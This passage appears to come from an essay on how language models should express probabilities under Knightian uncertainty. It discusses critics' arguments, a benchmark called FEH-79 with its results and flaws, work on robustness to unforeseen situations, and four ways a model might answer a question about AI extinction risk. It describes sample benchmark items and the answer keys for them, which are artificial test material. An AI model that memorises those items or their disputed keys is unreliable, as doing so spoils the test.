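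Some critics replied that the disagreement is about more than communication. If one person thinks detailed predictions about AI are a sound way to reason and another does not, more careful wording will only postpone the argument. Another reply was that doubting one's model is not in itself a reason for optimism. Someone who distrusts a model that predicts disaster has to fall back on an earlier expectation, which may also be pessimistic.

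Another critic asked people who call a subject unpredictable to explain why. In pinball, for example, one can show that small errors grow with every bounce until prediction fails. This gives a definite limit that others can check, unlike the claim that "there are too many possibilities." It is fair to ask a language model for the same kind of explanation when it declines to give a probability.

One suggestion was for forecasters to name the conditions under which their model would fail. Ngo answered that the hardest surprises are different because they make the model's concepts irrelevant. Forecasters can still list the failures they can imagine and say that the list is incomplete.

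Ngo's advice suits a language model that talks to people who follow either norm, but leaving out the number would lose the advantages of being able to compare and score forecasts. A model can give its reasons first and then its probability, and state whether that probability allows for its whole approach to the problem being wrong.

### A benchmark with "cannot be determined" as the right answer

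Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, built a benchmark of Knightian questions called FEH-79. Its 79 questions cover forecasts without precedents, invented scenarios, ethical dilemmas and strategic choices. To qualify, a question had to meet three conditions:

- Experts could not construct a defensible base rate.
- Language models did not agree on a definite answer.
- The question was rare or absent in training data.

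For the second condition, Bogdan asked four models multiple-choice questions five times each and rejected any question on which at least 80% of the replies gave the same definite answer. One rejected question was which type of asset would lose half its value first, and 94% of the replies chose commercial property. The replacement question was which two powers would sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. Questions still passed if the models agreed that the answer could not be determined.

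The main experiment used 31 of these questions, 20 of them forecasts, plus 14 control questions about arithmetic and known probabilities. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three versions of Qwen2.5, answered with different amounts of reasoning. On the Knightian questions, Bogdan counted only "cannot be determined" as correct.

| Instruction | Correct on Knightian questions |
|---|---|
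| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| Reason in about 7 steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the control questions stayed near 82%. The main statistical analysis confirmed the prediction Bogdan had registered in advance, with an estimated drop of 17.3 percentage points on the Knightian questions. The three Qwen models accounted for most of the effect. The results for GPT-4o and Claude were in the same direction but inconclusive on their own. But reasoning helped the smallest model, Phi-3.5. In another planned analysis, which allowed the effect to vary between questions, the evidence fell just short of the registered threshold.

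The experiment measured how often models declined to choose an answer, not how well they handled uncertainty. A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would get every Knightian question right. One sample question in the benchmark asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. A model that thinks this unlikely and answers "no" is marked wrong, even if its prediction proves correct. The plan was to take about half of the forecasting questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment, where people routinely assign probabilities to such events and are scored on them.

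Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o helped screen the questions they were later tested on. The screening removed questions to which the models gave the same definite answer and kept those on which they agreed to abstain, which probably raised the 77.1% figure.

At least one question in the pilot has an answer. The question defines a made-up type of sequence in which each term a(k+1) must be no larger than a(k) × (1 + 1/k), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on qualifies. It does, because every term is below 2 and the maximum the rule allows is never below 2. Bogdan's pilot analysis nevertheless treats "cannot be determined" as the correct response, and describes the model's move towards it during longer reasoning as an improvement.

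A more informative version would ask for a probability and its basis, which evaluators could check separately.

### Situations nobody thought to ask about

Lehman and colleagues address a different problem, robustness to Knightian uncertainty, which they define as an AI system's capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world after training will resemble the world during training. Developers add variety to training, but only of kinds they can anticipate.

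Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which keeps producing different organisms and discards those that can't survive what comes next. Zebra mussels crossed from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and spread through the North American Great Lakes, though nothing had prepared the species for those waters. They also warn that training hard against the risks developers have listed can make a system more fragile to risks they haven't listed. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) makes a related criticism of AI tests, which mostly use fixed environments or a series of similar ones, while real economies produce events with no statistical relationship to earlier ones.

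Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, and their examples of fragile systems predate the much stronger models of late 2026. But the argument still applies to forecasting benchmarks, where every question names the event, so a model never has to think of the possibility itself. A perfect score on ForecastBench would not show whether the model could have warned about something nobody had asked about.

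Evaluators could test how well a model estimates its chance of overlooking an important development, at least over periods of a year. Each January, they would ask it to list the ten developments most likely to matter in a field that year, and to give the probability that the most important one will be missing from the list. In December, independent raters who had not seen the list would choose the most important development. Evaluators could then check the stated probabilities for calibration over many fields and years.

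### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a language model for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The model has no record of similar events, but it can draw on the tournament's results and the arguments on both sides.

The model could answer "1%", which the user can compare with other risks and use in a calculation. But this answer leaves out that experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, and it looks the same as a 1% chance that an insurer has calculated from thousands of claims. The user also can't tell whether the model worked out the figure or repeated one from its training data.

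The model could refuse to give an estimate and say, "Nobody can put a meaningful probability on this." This tells the user that no record exists and avoids false precision, but it withholds what informed people believe, including that the median in both groups was no higher than 3%. A user deciding whether to donate money or change careers will still act on some estimate, perhaps one from a headline. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) objects to refusal as the standard response to uncertainty and argues that models should ask questions or look up information instead. Looking up information can't settle this question, but the model could find the published forecasts and ask what decision the user is facing.

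A range such as "between 0.1% and 10%" shows that the evidence doesn't support a precise figure, but it omits who would defend either end and what they disagree about. It may also mislead users about its middle, which could be about 5% (halfway between the ends) or 1% (ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper one). A user who needs a single figure could choose either. No outcome in 2100 could show whether the range had the right width.

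The model could instead give a number with its basis and the main disagreements:

"I estimate about 1%, but this is a judgment because there are no past cases to count. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%, and I chose a figure between them. The two groups disagree mainly about how much weight to give specific arguments that advanced AI would be hard to control, compared with humanity's record of surviving new technologies. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to trust their figure less, but faster progress would not necessarily lead to extinction. Good evidence about whether people can control much more capable systems would change my estimate."

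This answer lets the user compare the risk with others, look up both medians and decide which argument is more convincing. Someone with Knightian norms can ignore the 1% and discuss the reasons. The answer leaves out much, including higher estimates from people like Ord, who put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. It also takes longer to read, and some users will remember only the number. The 1% is no easier to test than a bare number, but the user can ask again in 2030 and see whether the model's reasons have changed along with its estimate.
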